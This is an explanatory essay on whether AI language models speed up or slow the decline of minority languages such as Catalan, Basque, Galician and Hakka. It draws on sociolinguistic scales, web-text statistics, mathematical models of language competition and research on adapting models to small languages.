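# AI language models and minority languages within states: language shift, unequal performance and assimilation pressure

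## How languages lose speakers, and how language models learn languages

Most states have one language that government, schools and business use by default, and others that smaller or less powerful groups speak. Spanish is the dominant language in Spain, where millions of people also speak Catalan, Galician or Basque. Mandarin is dominant in China, where people also speak Uyghur, Tibetan and many other languages. A minority language in this sense can have many speakers. More people can speak Catalan than Danish, for example.

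Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work better in a country's dominant language than in its minority languages. People use them to write letters, look things up, study and deal with offices, and a bilingual person has to choose a language for each task. Researchers disagree on whether this makes minority speakers give up their languages faster. Some expect it to, while others see the models as a cheap way to keep small languages in use. Still others think that schools, migration and family decisions will determine the outcome regardless of the models, or that the outcome depends on who controls the models.

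### Domains and transmission

In language shift, a community stops using one language and starts using another, usually over several generations. In the 1820s, around 97% of people in southern Carinthia, Austria, spoke Slovene as their native language. Today about 13% speak it and more than 85% speak German. Most of the change came from families who stayed and switched languages, and only a small part came from emigration and Nazi genocide.

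The standard account of how languages lose speakers goes back to the sociolinguist Joshua Fishman. Lewis and Simons (2010), in *Assessing Endangerment*, restate it in terms of domains. A domain is a combination of people, place and topic that goes with a particular language, such as talk with grandparents at home, a school lesson or a visit to the tax office. Over time speakers come to expect that language in that setting. When the expectation erodes, the language loses the domain. As these losses add up, parents may judge that another language will be worth more to their children, and the language then loses speakers as well.

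Fishman treated transmission, the passing of a language from parents to children, as the most important single factor in language shift. Transmission changes slowly, and chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, far less than a generation. A census could therefore already show an effect on domains, the settings in which people use a language, but could hardly show one on transmission yet.

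Fishman's 1991 Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (GIDS) has eight levels, with higher numbers for languages in a weaker position. At level 1, people use the language in education, work, mass media and government across the whole country. At level 4, schools still teach children to read and write it. At level 6, all generations speak it and children learn it first. At level 7, parents know it well enough to use with their elders but do not speak it to their children, and at level 8, only grandparents still speak it. Fishman put most minority communities at level 6.

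Lewis and Simons expanded this scale to thirteen levels, the EGIDS. They added level 0 for international languages and levels 9 and 10 for languages without speakers, and they split levels 6 and 8 in two. The split at level 6 is useful here because it separates languages that all parents pass on to their children (6a) from those that some parents have stopped passing on (6b). At 6b, few people in the community may notice that anything is wrong. An analyst can place a language by asking at most three questions. If people speak it mainly at home, the analyst asks whether all parents pass it on and, if not, which is the youngest generation that still speaks it well.

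Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages*, part of a reference catalogue of the world's languages, explains that its compilers estimate a language's level separately for each country, because the same language can be at different levels on two sides of a border. In Spain, for example, a regional government, schools and a public broadcaster use Basque, which matches level 2. In France, after a century of French-only schooling, families in many areas had almost stopped passing Basque on by the 1960s, which is nearer to level 7, although Basque-medium schools have since slowed the decline. French Flemish, the Dutch dialect of the area around Dunkirk, has declined further. Families stopped passing it on in the 1930s and 1940s, and most of its active speakers are over 60, which fits the description of level 8a.

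A language's level also affects which of its uses a chatbot could displace. Lewis and Simons describe 6a as a stable arrangement in which people speak the local language and write in another. In such a community, a text chatbot that works only in the dominant language does not displace any use of the minority language, though a voice assistant might. Catalan and Basque in Spain have much more written use that a text chatbot could displace, including newspapers, schoolbooks and official letters.

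### Why most minority speakers have a choice

A minority speaker who wants a job, a university place or a court hearing generally needs the dominant national language. Speakers of the dominant language seldom need the minority one, so minority speakers account for most of the bilingualism within a state. The pattern holds well beyond Europe. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) notes that most Indigenous communities are multilingual and often use contact languages, which developed between peoples, to take part in the wider economy and deal with civic services. Communities usually become bilingual before they shift to the dominant language. In Brussels, growing numbers of Dutch speakers learned French from 1880 on, and the number of people who spoke only French rose after 1910.

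People who write to a chatbot in Catalan could almost always write in Spanish instead. If the model's Catalan is bad, they can usually still get help, but they may get it in Spanish.

Not everyone who speaks a smaller language also speaks a larger one. *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (2022) contrasts Papiamento, the creole of Aruba and Curaçao, most of whose speakers are also fluent in a larger language, with Haitian Creole, whose speakers mostly do not know the prestige language, French. A model that works poorly in Haitian Creole shuts these speakers out altogether. This is a serious access problem, but it differs from language shift because people cannot switch to a language they do not know. Some elderly people and small children in otherwise bilingual communities are in the same position.

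### How a model learns a language from text

Nobody teaches a language model grammar. Developers cut text into tokens, which are pieces as long as a word or as short as a letter, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of T tokens the model computes a probability as a product:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in the training text. After the Catalan words "Bon dia, com", a model trained on a lot of Catalan gives a high probability to "estàs". The model learns spelling, agreement, idiom and many facts this way, as developers repeat the process over trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Later training turns the model into an assistant, but most of its command of a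 language dates from this first stage. When a language has less training text, the model receives fewer corrections in it. Models also apply what they learn in one language to others, especially related ones, which improves their Catalan but also introduces Spanish constructions into it.

Tokenization favours languages with a lot of text. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, uses a fixed list of pieces drawn from frequent strings of letters. A common English word is often a single token, while a Basque word breaks into several. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of web text in almost 200 languages and counts its tokens with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 model, which has 256,000 pieces. It also gives token counts for the collection's second release, and *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies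 (HPLT)* (2025) gives character counts for that release. Dividing the characters by the tokens gives about 4.4 characters per token for English, 4.1 for Spanish, 3.3 for Catalan and 3.0 for Basque. A Catalan text therefore takes roughly a quarter more tokens than a Spanish text of the same length, and users pay more for it when a service charges by the token.

### Why text on the web is so uneven

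Most training text comes from the public web, and the amount in a language is a poor guide to how many people speak it. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) opens with Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers, and Icelandic, which has about 320,000. The second HPLT release holds 0.14 billion words of Javanese and 1.54 billion of Icelandic, or about two words per Javanese speaker and 4,800 per Icelandic speaker.

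Khanna and Li attribute such contrasts to colonial hierarchies and the institutional investment that followed them. On their map, even small European languages mostly have more web presence than their speaker numbers would predict, while languages in much of Africa have less. Colonial history does not fully explain the case of Javanese, because Indonesian comes from the same former Dutch colony and the same release holds 54.6 billion words of it, some 400 times as many as of Javanese. Indonesia made Indonesian the language of the state and its schools, as Iceland did with Icelandic. The kinds of text found on the web are consistent with this explanation. Oepen and colleagues find that news reports are the most common kind in most languages, and that sales descriptions are as common or more common in the larger European ones. Newspapers and shops write in the language that dominates their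 domain. The amount of web text in a language therefore follows the domains where it is used more closely than its number of speakers, and models have little text to learn from in a language that is no longer used in the press and in offices.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of how researchers use that label, lists other reasons that data is scarce, such as communities having few digital devices and text being in formats that web crawlers cannot collect. One of its examples is Quechua, which has millions of speakers. Crawlers also miss private messages, where many people write a language they never use in public.

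Khanna and Li also count some 2,000 "invisible giants", vigorous languages with almost no web presence, and describe them as having millions of speakers. Javanese does, but most of the group cannot. A language qualifies by scoring above the median for vitality and below the median for web presence, and Lewis and Simons count just over half of the world's languages as having fewer than 10,000 speakers.

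The available text may also be unrepresentative. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes another public collection, sorted into 1,868 pairs of language and script. In 70% of these pairs, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. A model can learn a good deal of grammar from scripture, but not everyday language, such as how people complain about a phone bill. Some documents also have the wrong language label, and these errors tend to occur between neighbouring languages. Native or fluent speakers who checked samples of HPLT 3.0 estimated that 19% to 31% of "Asturian" documents were in another language, often Spanish. For Catalan the figure was at most 2%.

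### Three layers

For most minority speakers the result is a three-layer order, with English at the top, the dominant national language in the middle and the minority language at the bottom. Estimates of the gap between the first two vary. In HPLT 3.0 English has 24 times as many tokens as Spanish, but English was deduplicated less thoroughly. In the second release the ratio is between eight and nine to one. W3Techs (2026) found a similar ratio among websites, with English on 49.7% and Spanish on 6.1% at the end of June.

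The gap between the lower two layers is often much larger. The table uses character counts from *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, because words in Chinese and Tibetan can't be counted by the spaces between them.

| Dominant national language | Characters | Minority language | Characters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.95 trillion | Catalan | 60 billion | 32 to 1 |
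| Spanish | 1.95 trillion | Basque | 6.1 billion | 320 to 1 |
| Indonesian | 384 billion | Javanese | 0.94 billion | 410 to 1 |
| Chinese (simplified script) | 2.35 trillion | Uyghur | 1.7 billion | 1,350 to 1 |
| English | 17.1 trillion | Welsh | 2.4 billion | 7,100 to 1 |
| Chinese (simplified script) | 2.35 trillion | Tibetan | 0.27 billion | 8,800 to 1 |

A Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter, so the Chinese rows if anything understate the gap. In Wales the top two layers are both English, so Welsh competes directly with the best-supplied language. Catalan is unusually well placed for a minority language, and its position is roughly similar in other collections. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, gives Spanish 8.88% and Catalan 0.34% of the documents in its main non-English source, a ratio of 26 to 1. Danish, a national language with fewer speakers than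 Catalan, still has a larger share of web text. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) lists Danish at 0.44% of pages and Catalan at 0.17% in the September 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose archive supplies much of this text.

These are ratios of raw text, and developers can change the mix they train on. Apertus's developers, for example, kept only the best 10% or 33% of the documents in twenty large languages, including Spanish. A 32 to 1 ratio in text also does not imply a similar ratio in the quality of answers.

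For language shift, the gap in model performance between a minority language and the state's dominant language often matters more than the gap with English, which AI research usually measures. A Catalan speaker who gives up on using Catalan with a chatbot will usually switch to Spanish, and a Uyghur speaker to Mandarin, because those are the other languages they know best. If a model halved the gap between its Catalan and its English but its Spanish improved by as much as its Catalan, the incentive to use Spanish could stay the same. English is also an option where people read it comfortably, as many do in Aruba.

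### When a change of language counts as marginalisation

Multilingual people often switch languages for their own reasons. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) asks which languages people in Aruba and Curaçao choose with a chatbot, and whether the same person changes language when the topic moves from institutions to culture. Most people there use Dutch, English, Spanish and Papiamento, the local creole, in daily life. Someone might ask about a tax letter in Dutch because the letter is in Dutch, and would do so even if the model's Papiamento were flawless. Someone else might begin in Papiamento, get a clumsy answer and continue in Dutch. These two uses of Dutch could look much the same in a chat log.

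Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, a conceptual paper on Hakka in Taiwan, separates the two cases. The switching that matters is the additional switching that unequal technological support causes among people who would otherwise have stayed in the minority language. Put as a quantity, for people who are able to do a task in the minority language and would rather do so:

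marginalisation = share who switch with the support that exists − share who would switch if support were equal

Suppose 40 of 100 such Catalan speakers switch to Spanish when they draft a complaint with today's model, and 25 would still switch if the model were equally good in both languages. Marginalisation is then the difference, 15 percentage points. The other 25 switch for other reasons, perhaps because the company's complaints department reads Spanish.

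The second term is harder to estimate because nobody can observe it directly. A study has to vary the model's quality, or use a time when that quality changes, and compare people of similar proficiency and prior preference on similar tasks. Chang proposes the effect for such studies to test and reports no measurement of it, so a drift from Hakka to Mandarin out of convenience remains a proposed mechanism.

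The word "rather" is a weak point in the definition. Someone who has used only Spanish software for twenty years may now prefer Spanish on a screen. That preference counts as free choice under the definition, which therefore tends to miss harm that earlier technology has already done. The definition also measures switching in tasks, which is not the same as language shift. A person can use Spanish with a chatbot for decades and still speak Catalan to their children. For switching to affect whether parents pass on a minority language, it would have to be common enough to end the language's use in a whole domain, and parents would have to conclude from that loss that the language was no longer worth passing on.

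## The case that AI speeds up language shift

People who expect AI to speed up language shift argue that it starts with chatbots answering somewhat worse in minority languages. Bilingual people then use the dominant national language when the answer matters, and after a while they do so out of habit. If enough of them do, the minority language loses a domain, such as schoolwork or business letters. People then write less in it, so developers have less new text to train on, and later models lag further behind in that language, which gives bilingual people more reason to switch.

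On this view, AI can speed up language shift without being its main cause and without anyone wanting a language to disappear, but only if every link in the causal chain holds. Researchers have measured the first link and part of the last, but the links in between are supported mostly by argument.

### Displacement by friction

The fullest version of the argument is in *PUNT i ACCENT*, a diagnosis of Catalan's position online published in February 2026 by Accent Obert, the Catalan foundation that runs the .cat internet domain. The report lists "displacement by friction" as the first of three risks from generative AI. If models answer more accurately in Spanish or English, users may abandon Catalan, above all in education and at work, where people choose whichever language gives the best result. The other two risks are dependence on models built by foreign companies and a flatter Catalan full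 of constructions from other languages.

In *Primer va ser el punt. Ara toca posar-hi l’accent*, an essay for town councils, the foundation's director, Joan Abellà, imagines a sixth-form student writing about the postwar years in her village. She asks ChatGPT in Catalan and gets a correct but slightly less precise answer. Next time, without thinking about it, she asks in Spanish or English because she is in a hurry and wants the best result. Abellà holds that languages now die largely this way, without decrees or prohibitions, as small frictions add up in favour of the easier language.

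The example combines several claims. The claim that answers are worse in Catalan can be measured, and the large systems scored 27% lower on average in Catalan than in English on Accent Obert's own benchmark. It is less certain that the student notices. She sees clumsy Catalan at once, but she can't tell that an answer is slightly less precise unless she asks the same question in both languages. Clumsy Catalan should therefore drive more switching than lower accuracy does, but it also becomes less of a problem as models become fluent. All twelve leading chatbots that Accent Obert checked can already hold a written conversation in Catalan.

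There is some evidence that people use a different language with AI than at home. The students in *Beyond Bilingual* most often named Papiamentu/o as the language they use with family and English as the one they use with AI, although they may choose English for reasons other than the quality of the answers. Evidence that this choice becomes a habit is harder to find. A study would have to follow the same Catalan speakers for months and check whether they returned to Catalan once AI gave better answers in it. Accent Obert concedes that no one has systematically measured where people use Catalan online, how good it is there or how great the risk of displacement is.

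Abellà relies instead on a survey of language use. The share of people in Catalonia who use Catalan more than any other language fell from 46% in 2003 to 32.6% in 2023, and more than half of Catalan speakers say they change language to avoid problems. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so almost all of this decline came before chatbots. In addition, the problems speakers want to avoid are with other people, such as a shop assistant who does not understand Catalan or a colleague who objects to it, whereas a chatbot understands Catalan and does not object. The survey shows that Catalan speakers readily switch languages under social pressure. This makes it plausible that they would also switch when a chatbot answers worse in Catalan, but the survey contains no evidence that they do.

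### Four mechanisms in Chang's framework

Chang breaks the process into four mechanisms, using Hakka in Taiwan as the example. The first is representational asymmetry, where training and evaluation data cover some languages, and some varieties of a language, much better than others. The second is functional exclusion, where users cannot complete a task reliably in the language or need repeated corrections to do so. The third is homogenising transformation, where a model rewriting or translating a text replaces dialect words, kinship terms or forms of politeness with standard ones. The fourth is recursive marginalisation, where earlier disadvantages affect what people write later and so what later models learn from.

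Accent Obert's friction corresponds to functional exclusion. Chang stresses that the four mechanisms can work at the same time and are not a sequence that every language follows. A remedy for one mechanism may make another worse. For example, a chatbot fluent in standard Hakka would remove much of the friction and might keep people using the language, but it might also draw speakers of its several dialects towards a single written form.

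Chang derives eight propositions from the framework and has tested none of them. Four concern harm:

- Greater imbalance in data goes with larger gaps in performance.
- Worse performance in the minority language increases switching among people who can and want to use it.
- Rewriting by AI reduces dialect variation even where it keeps the meaning.
- Over time, less human writing and more reuse of machine-written text narrow the range of language in later data, unless people intervene.

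Of the eight propositions, the second restates Abellà's example as a claim that an experiment could refute, and four concern remedies, such as giving communities authority over how developers evaluate and correct a model. None concerns language transmission, which Chang expects to depend on families, schools and communities.

### How a language loses a domain online

In *Digital Language Death* (2013), written before chatbots came into wide use, the mathematical linguist András Kornai starts from three signs that a language is dying: other languages take over whole functions such as commerce, young people lose respect for it, and its younger speakers know only a simplified version. He then looks for the same signs online. A language loses functions there when its speakers text, shop and deal with officials in another language, and it loses prestige when young people think it unsuitable for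 a screen.

Kornai collected data on 8,426 languages, including their numbers of speakers, the size of their Wikipedias and the availability of spellcheckers. He then trained statistical classifiers on clear cases and used them to sort the rest. He found that fewer than 5% of languages could still "ascend", his term for coming into regular use in digital communication. He thought the chances were especially poor where most speakers are bilingual in a thriving language, and singled out the minority languages of the British Isles.

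Kornai's most striking case is Norwegian, which has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. An estimated seven people use Bokmål for every one who uses Nynorsk. When Kornai's team crawled Norwegian websites, it found 1,620 million words of Bokmål and 26 million of Nynorsk, a ratio of 62 to 1. Since public bodies publish in both, he estimated that Nynorsk made up well under 1% of what ordinary users wrote. People abandoned Nynorsk online even though the law treated the two standards equally. This is good evidence for the middle of the chain, at least where switching takes almost no effort. But the case shows the loss of a written domain without any language shift, because Nynorsk and Bokmål are two ways of writing one language, and a person who stops using Nynorsk on a blog still speaks the same dialect.

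The chain does not apply in this form to most languages in the failing 95%, because they had little written use to lose. Mandinka, in West Africa, had 1.35 million speakers and no sign of decline in speech, but fewer than 1% of its speakers could read and write it.

Kornai's data also fit the opposite causal direction, in which weakness offline leads to absence online. The best predictor of a language's digital status was its traditional status on the EGIDS scale. Piedmontese, with two to three million speakers around Turin, had hardly any digital presence, and Kornai himself attributes such cases to prestige and functions that the languages had lost by the Industrial Revolution. His data come only from 2012 and 2013, so they cannot show whether languages that failed online later lost speakers faster than others, which friction theorists need to establish.

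Some of his pessimism is also out of date. When he wrote, machine translation needed about a billion words of text in each language, and he doubted that most small languages would ever have that much, but chatbots need less. Welsh, whose chances he called slim, has a sizeable body of text online, although a web crawl does not distinguish what people chose to write in Welsh from what officials had to translate.

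### From less text to worse models

Language shift and poor AI performance could reinforce each other if less writing in a language leads to worse models. Part of this is well established. Studies reviewed in *Beyond Bilingual* find a strong correlation between a language's share of the training text and a model's performance in it. However, one of those studies found that adding text in other languages helped a low-resource language as much as enlarging its own text by up to a third, with the largest gains from languages with similar grammar.

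A fall in new writing widens the gap in model performance between languages only slowly, because existing text stays on the web. If Catalans stopped writing Catalan tomorrow, next year's models could still learn from what they had already written. The models' Catalan would become dated, and their Spanish would pull ahead as the amount of Spanish text grew, but their Catalan would not otherwise get worse.

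Machine-written text could do more damage. When developers train a model on the output of earlier models, rare words and constructions tend to disappear, an effect that researchers call model collapse. Chang cites 2024 experiments by Guo and colleagues in which repeated training of this kind made vocabulary, syntax and meaning less varied. *Position* (2026), a paper on the threat of model collapse to low-resource communities, describes a simulation that added 5,000 generated samples for each language to the data. The low-resource languages moved furthest from their original distribution. The paper also notes that communities may generate text to keep their language visible in large datasets and spoil their own data by doing so. These results come from models and don't show whether any community's real stock of text has deteriorated enough to change how people use the language.

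When speakers switch to a dominant language, companies may also see less demand for products in the minority language. The foundation Accent Obert estimates that households in Spain's Catalan-speaking territories have 20 to 25 million computers, phones and tablets, and that only one in five has Catalan set as its preferred language. Genís Roca, its president, argues that technology companies treat these settings as a measure of demand, although many more people speak the language. If he is right, switching could reduce investment in Catalan long before it reduced the supply of Catalan text. He does not name any product decision that a company based on these settings.

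Khanna and Li predict a feedback loop in which a language's weak digital presence speeds its decline offline. They did not observe this loop, because they had no earlier scores for vitality and web presence to compare with their own.

### How far a small loss of status could go

None of this indicates how much a small disadvantage matters. It might bring the end of a language forward by a few years, or it might decide whether the language survives. Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz, then at Cornell University, published an equation that allows a rough answer, in *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (2003). They assume a population in which everyone speaks exactly one of two languages and may change to the other:

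dx/dt = (1 − x)·c·x^a·s − x·c·(1 − x)^a·(1 − s)

Here x is the share of the population that speaks the minority language, 1 − x is the share that speaks the dominant one, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes over time. The minority language's status, s, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the social and economic opportunities the language gives its speakers. The dominant language's status is 1 − s. The constant c sets the overall speed of change, and the exponent a determines how strongly a language's appeal depends on its number of speakers. When a is above 1, a language with few speakers attracts disproportionately few new ones.

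The first term is the gain in speakers, which equals the share who speak the dominant language (1 − x) multiplied by the rate at which they switch (c·x^a·s). The second term is the loss, calculated in the same way. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records from 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. The exponent a averaged about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the values of status (s) in their published charts lie between 0.26 and 0.46.

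The language holds steady when gains equal losses:

(1 − x)·x^a·s = x·(1 − x)^a·(1 − s)

The constant c has dropped out. Dividing both sides by x·(1 − x) gives

x^(a−1)·s = (1 − x)^(a−1)·(1 − s)

and putting the shares on one side gives the tipping point:

x/(1 − x) = ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(a−1))

When a is above 1, a language grows until everyone speaks it if its share of speakers is above this level, and disappears if its share is below it.

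Suppose, as an illustration, that a minority language has a status of 0.45 and that poor AI support lowers it to 0.40. With a = 1.31, the tipping point rises from about 66% of the population to about 79%. A language spoken by 70% of the population would then decline instead of growing. One spoken by 30% would decline in both cases, but about 1.4 times as fast at the lower status.

The 30% case is typical. Whenever s is below 0.5, the tipping point is above half the population, so a language with both fewer speakers and lower status is already in decline. To hold steady at 30%, it would need a status of about 0.57, higher than that of the dominant language. In this equation, AI can therefore hardly start the decline of an ordinary minority language, but it can speed up or slow that decline. If good AI support raised the status from 0.45 to 0.50, the decline of the language at 30% would slow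 by more than 40%.

The figures need caution because nobody has estimated how AI affects s, and the drop of 0.05 is arbitrary. The tipping point is also very sensitive to a. When a is one standard deviation higher, at 1.56, the two tipping points are 59% and 67%. When it is one standard deviation lower, at 1.06, they are 97% and over 99%. The change in speed varies less, from 1.3 to 1.8 times. The model's good fit to history is weaker support than it seems, because most of the records trace a smooth decline and c, s, a and the starting share could all be adjusted to match. For Quechua in Huánuco, Peru, the history itself had to be reconstructed from the share of Catholic masses offered in the language.

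Status can also change in response to decline. Abrams and Strogatz point to Quebec, where laws, schooling and advertising slowed the decline of French. When they extended the equation so that policy adjusts status (s) in response to decline, both languages survived in the model.

A more basic problem for the friction argument is that the equation assumes everyone has only one language, while the people in Abellà's example can use either.

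### What changes when people can speak both

Galicia, where the physicists Jorge Mira and Ángel Paredes lived, was a counterexample, because most Galicians spoke both Galician and Castilian Spanish. In *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* (2005), they added a bilingual group to the equation and a new number, k, between 0 and 1. Of the people who take up the other language, a fraction k keep their first language and become bilingual, and the rest replace it. Mira and Paredes interpreted k as the similarity of the two languages, since similar languages are easier to learn. For Galicia they estimated k at 0.80 and the status of Galician at 0.26. They found that if k is high enough for a given status, both languages survive, with the weaker one spoken by bilinguals.

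Survival is possible in this version but far from assured. In *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete*, Mira, Seoane and Nieto (2010) ran the equations for every value of status (s) and similarity (k), with a set at 1.31. A bilingual group could last only if k was above about 0.35, and among similar languages, the more unequal their status, the higher k had to be. Galician fell just inside the zone of eventual extinction. Even so, Mira and colleagues expected that about half of Galicians would still be bilingual at the end of this century and the other half would speak only Castilian. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017), a review of such models, describes a range of intermediate outcomes, some with a large presence of the minority language.

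Small changes in status matter more for Galician than they would in the original equation because the language is near the border between slow extinction and lasting bilingualism. With k at 0.80, the steady states place that border at a Galician status of about 0.29, and Galician's estimated status is 0.26. A modest gain could move Galician across the border into lasting bilingualism, and a modest loss would move it further away. The calculation assumes that status stays constant for generations, which Mira and colleagues list among the limitations of their model.

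In this version, a chatbot that can answer in either language has only an indirect effect. People rarely change groups during their lives, so the groups change mainly between generations, when bilingual parents have a child who speaks only Castilian. A bilingual woman who uses Castilian with a chatbot stays in the bilingual group. Her choice affects the outcome only if it lowers the status of Galician among people raising children, or if it changes k.

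The second possibility is open because k can reflect more than similarity. *Modeling two-language competition dynamics* (2012) notes that economic need or social policy can also lead people to add a language instead of replacing one. A chatbot might raise k by letting learners of Galician practise at any hour. It might also lower k by translating letters written in Galician for newcomers who then never learn the language. Nobody has estimated either effect.

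### Bilinguals who do not recognise each other

Schools in the Basque Country, Ireland and Wales keep producing people who know the minority language, but these people use it much less than their numbers would suggest. In *A behavioural model of minority language shift*, Uriarte and Sperlich (2021) consider status "meaningless" as an explanation there, because the majority and minority languages are both official in all three places and bilinguals want the minority language to thrive. They argue instead that bilinguals use it less because they do not recognise each other as bilingual.

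They model a conversation between strangers as a game. Each bilingual follows one of two strategies. A person who plays Reveal opens in Basque, and one who plays Hide opens in Spanish and changes only if the other person speaks Basque. Let α be the share of bilinguals in the town, m the value to a bilingual of a conversation in Basque, n the lower value of one in Spanish, and f the discomfort of opening in Basque to someone who turns out not to speak it. Reveal brings a gain of m − n only when the other person is a bilingual who would have hidden. It costs f whenever the other person speaks only Spanish. If p is the share of bilinguals who play Reveal, the two strategies are equally good when

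α·(1 − p)·(m − n) = (1 − α)·f

and the share who reveal settles at

p = 1 − (1 − α)·f / (α·(m − n))

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 30% of a town is bilingual and that the discomfort is a fifth of the extra value of a Basque conversation. The share of bilinguals who reveal that they speak Basque then settles at 53%. When two bilinguals meet by chance, there is a 22% probability that both hide it and talk in Spanish, although each would have preferred Basque.

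Sperlich and Uriarte's earlier paper, *The economics of minority language use* (2019), gives three reasons why bilinguals fail to recognise each other: many think it impolite to open a conversation in Basque, people who learned the language at school feel insecure speaking it, and in the Spanish Basque Country bilinguals and monolinguals have much the same accent. In cities, strangers have no other way to tell who speaks Basque.

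The Basque figures fit this account. Surveyors record the language of conversations they overhear in the street. Between 1993 and 2016, the share of people who speak Basque rose from 22.3% to 28.4%, while Basque's share of street conversation rose from 11.8% to 13.7% in 2006, then fell to 12.6%. Uriarte and Sperlich fitted the game to local data for all three languages and got a close match, though they accept that other theories might fit equally well. Their dismissal of status is less convincing. Equal standing in law does not give two languages equal value in the job market, and Abrams and Strogatz used "status" to mean that kind of opportunity. Uriarte and Sperlich also warn that the game may not suit closely related languages such as Catalan and Spanish, because it assumes that two people can communicate only if they use the same language.

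A bilingual user needs to find out only once that a chatbot reads Basque, and can then start in Basque without embarrassing anyone. In the game, the user should choose Basque whenever m is greater than n, meaning that the wish to use Basque outweighs any loss in the quality of the answer. Worse answers in Basque therefore have little effect on committed speakers but a large effect on people who are nearly indifferent. The researchers who proposed the game suspect that indifference is growing in strongly Basque-speaking towns, where the language seems safe. In Bermeo, on the coast, Basque fell from 60% of street conversation in 2006 to 34% in 2016, although the surveyors do not count conversations that mix the two languages. If the researchers are right, worse answers could most easily move people away from Basque in the places where it looks strongest.

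The language a chatbot opens in also matters. A chatbot that greets everyone in Spanish and switches only when the user writes Basque follows the Hide strategy. If the user also hides, the conversation stays in Spanish however good the model's Basque is. Both conversations in *Beyond Bilingual* began with an English greeting, and English dominated both, although the participants knew they could answer in any language. Every participant received the same greeting, so the study cannot show how much of the English was due to it. Some Welsh speakers wear a badge to let strangers know that they can be addressed in Welsh. A chatbot's greeting in the minority language would likewise let users know that they can write in it, and would cost a developer far less than closing the gap in performance.

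## The case that AI helps small languages survive

Optimists accept much of the friction argument and expect good digital tools to slow language shift. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Meta's speech recognition system, agrees that a lack of such tools speeds it up. Few minority languages used to have them, because building them took a lot of data and labour for a small number of users. Optimists hold that it now takes so much less of both that translation, transcription and chatbots are feasible for many more languages. Some also expect translation to remove the main reason for learning a dominant language.

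### Learning a small language from a large one

A model trained mostly on English and Spanish learns many things that aren't specific to either language, such as how to add, how to structure a complaint or that tenants pay rent. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings in different languages tend to get similar lists. When developers train the model on Basque, it can reuse what it learned about rent. It mainly has to learn that *alokairu* means rent and how Basque grammar joins words. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. It works best between related languages, so Basque, which has no known relatives, is a hard test.

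Developers use transfer by continuing to train an open model, such as Meta's Llama, to predict the next token in Basque text. Because its parameters already work for other languages, the model needs far less text than one that starts from random values. *Using the Basque language in large language models and chatbots*, an article on the Basque science site Zientzia.eus, explains that training a model from scratch would take more text than exists in Basque and more money than Basque institutions have.

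A model being adapted to a small language still needs training text in a large one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports average scores on four Basque multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 26%. A small Llama 2 model scored 27.4%. Further training on Basque alone raised this only to 28.8%, but training on Basque and English together raised it to 34.1%. The model trained only on Basque probably lost abilities it had acquired in English, so it had little left to transfer.

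Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, tested how far the method goes. Their corpus held 4.3 million Basque documents, about 3.5 billion tokens, whereas the initial training of a large model uses trillions. They trained 17 variants of a small Llama 3.1 model and found that the Basque corpus raised accuracy by up to 12 percentage points. Starting from a version that already followed English instructions worked better than teaching a raw model to follow them, which was useful because no large set of instructions written in Basque existed. They then applied the best-performing approach to a 70-billion-parameter model. In a public trial, 1,680 Basque speakers compared pairs of answers, and the model came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading commercial models of late 2024.

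The extra training may help most with the language people speak at home. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026) compared a Basque-trained model of this family with the original Llama on short stories about everyday objects. In standard Basque, the original was slightly better at judging which stories were plausible (84.8% against 81.5%), but the Basque-trained model more often gave the right physical reasons (30.5% against 26.8%). In the western dialect, the Basque-trained model was better on every measure.

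But a "modest" corpus is still out of reach for most languages. Basque has over twenty times as much web text as Tibetan, and Tibetan has more than most. Chatbots also need people to write examples of good answers and rate them, and the large companies do not share this data. Zientzia.eus adds that running a public chatbot is expensive even after it has been trained.

### What counts as a supported language

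Meta's speech recognition system Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier system had covered. OpenAI's widely used Whisper covers 99. To be included, a language needed an established writing system and some transcribed recordings for training, regardless of how many people spoke it. For several hundred languages, Keren and colleagues paid native speakers to make recordings, aiming for an hour of speech from each of ten people per language.

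The usual measure of quality is the character error rate:

character error rate = (wrong + missing + extra characters) / characters in the correct transcript

Keren and colleagues use 10% as their threshold for acceptable quality. Their largest model met it in 1,237 of 1,570 languages, or 79%. A second breakdown, by the amount of transcribed speech available for training, shows where it failed:

| Transcribed speech | Languages | Error rate under 10% | Share |
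|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 | 36% |

The threshold is lenient. If errors fell at random, a 10% character error rate would put at least one error in 41% of five-letter words. Real errors cluster, so the true share is lower, but someone dictating a letter would still have a lot to correct.

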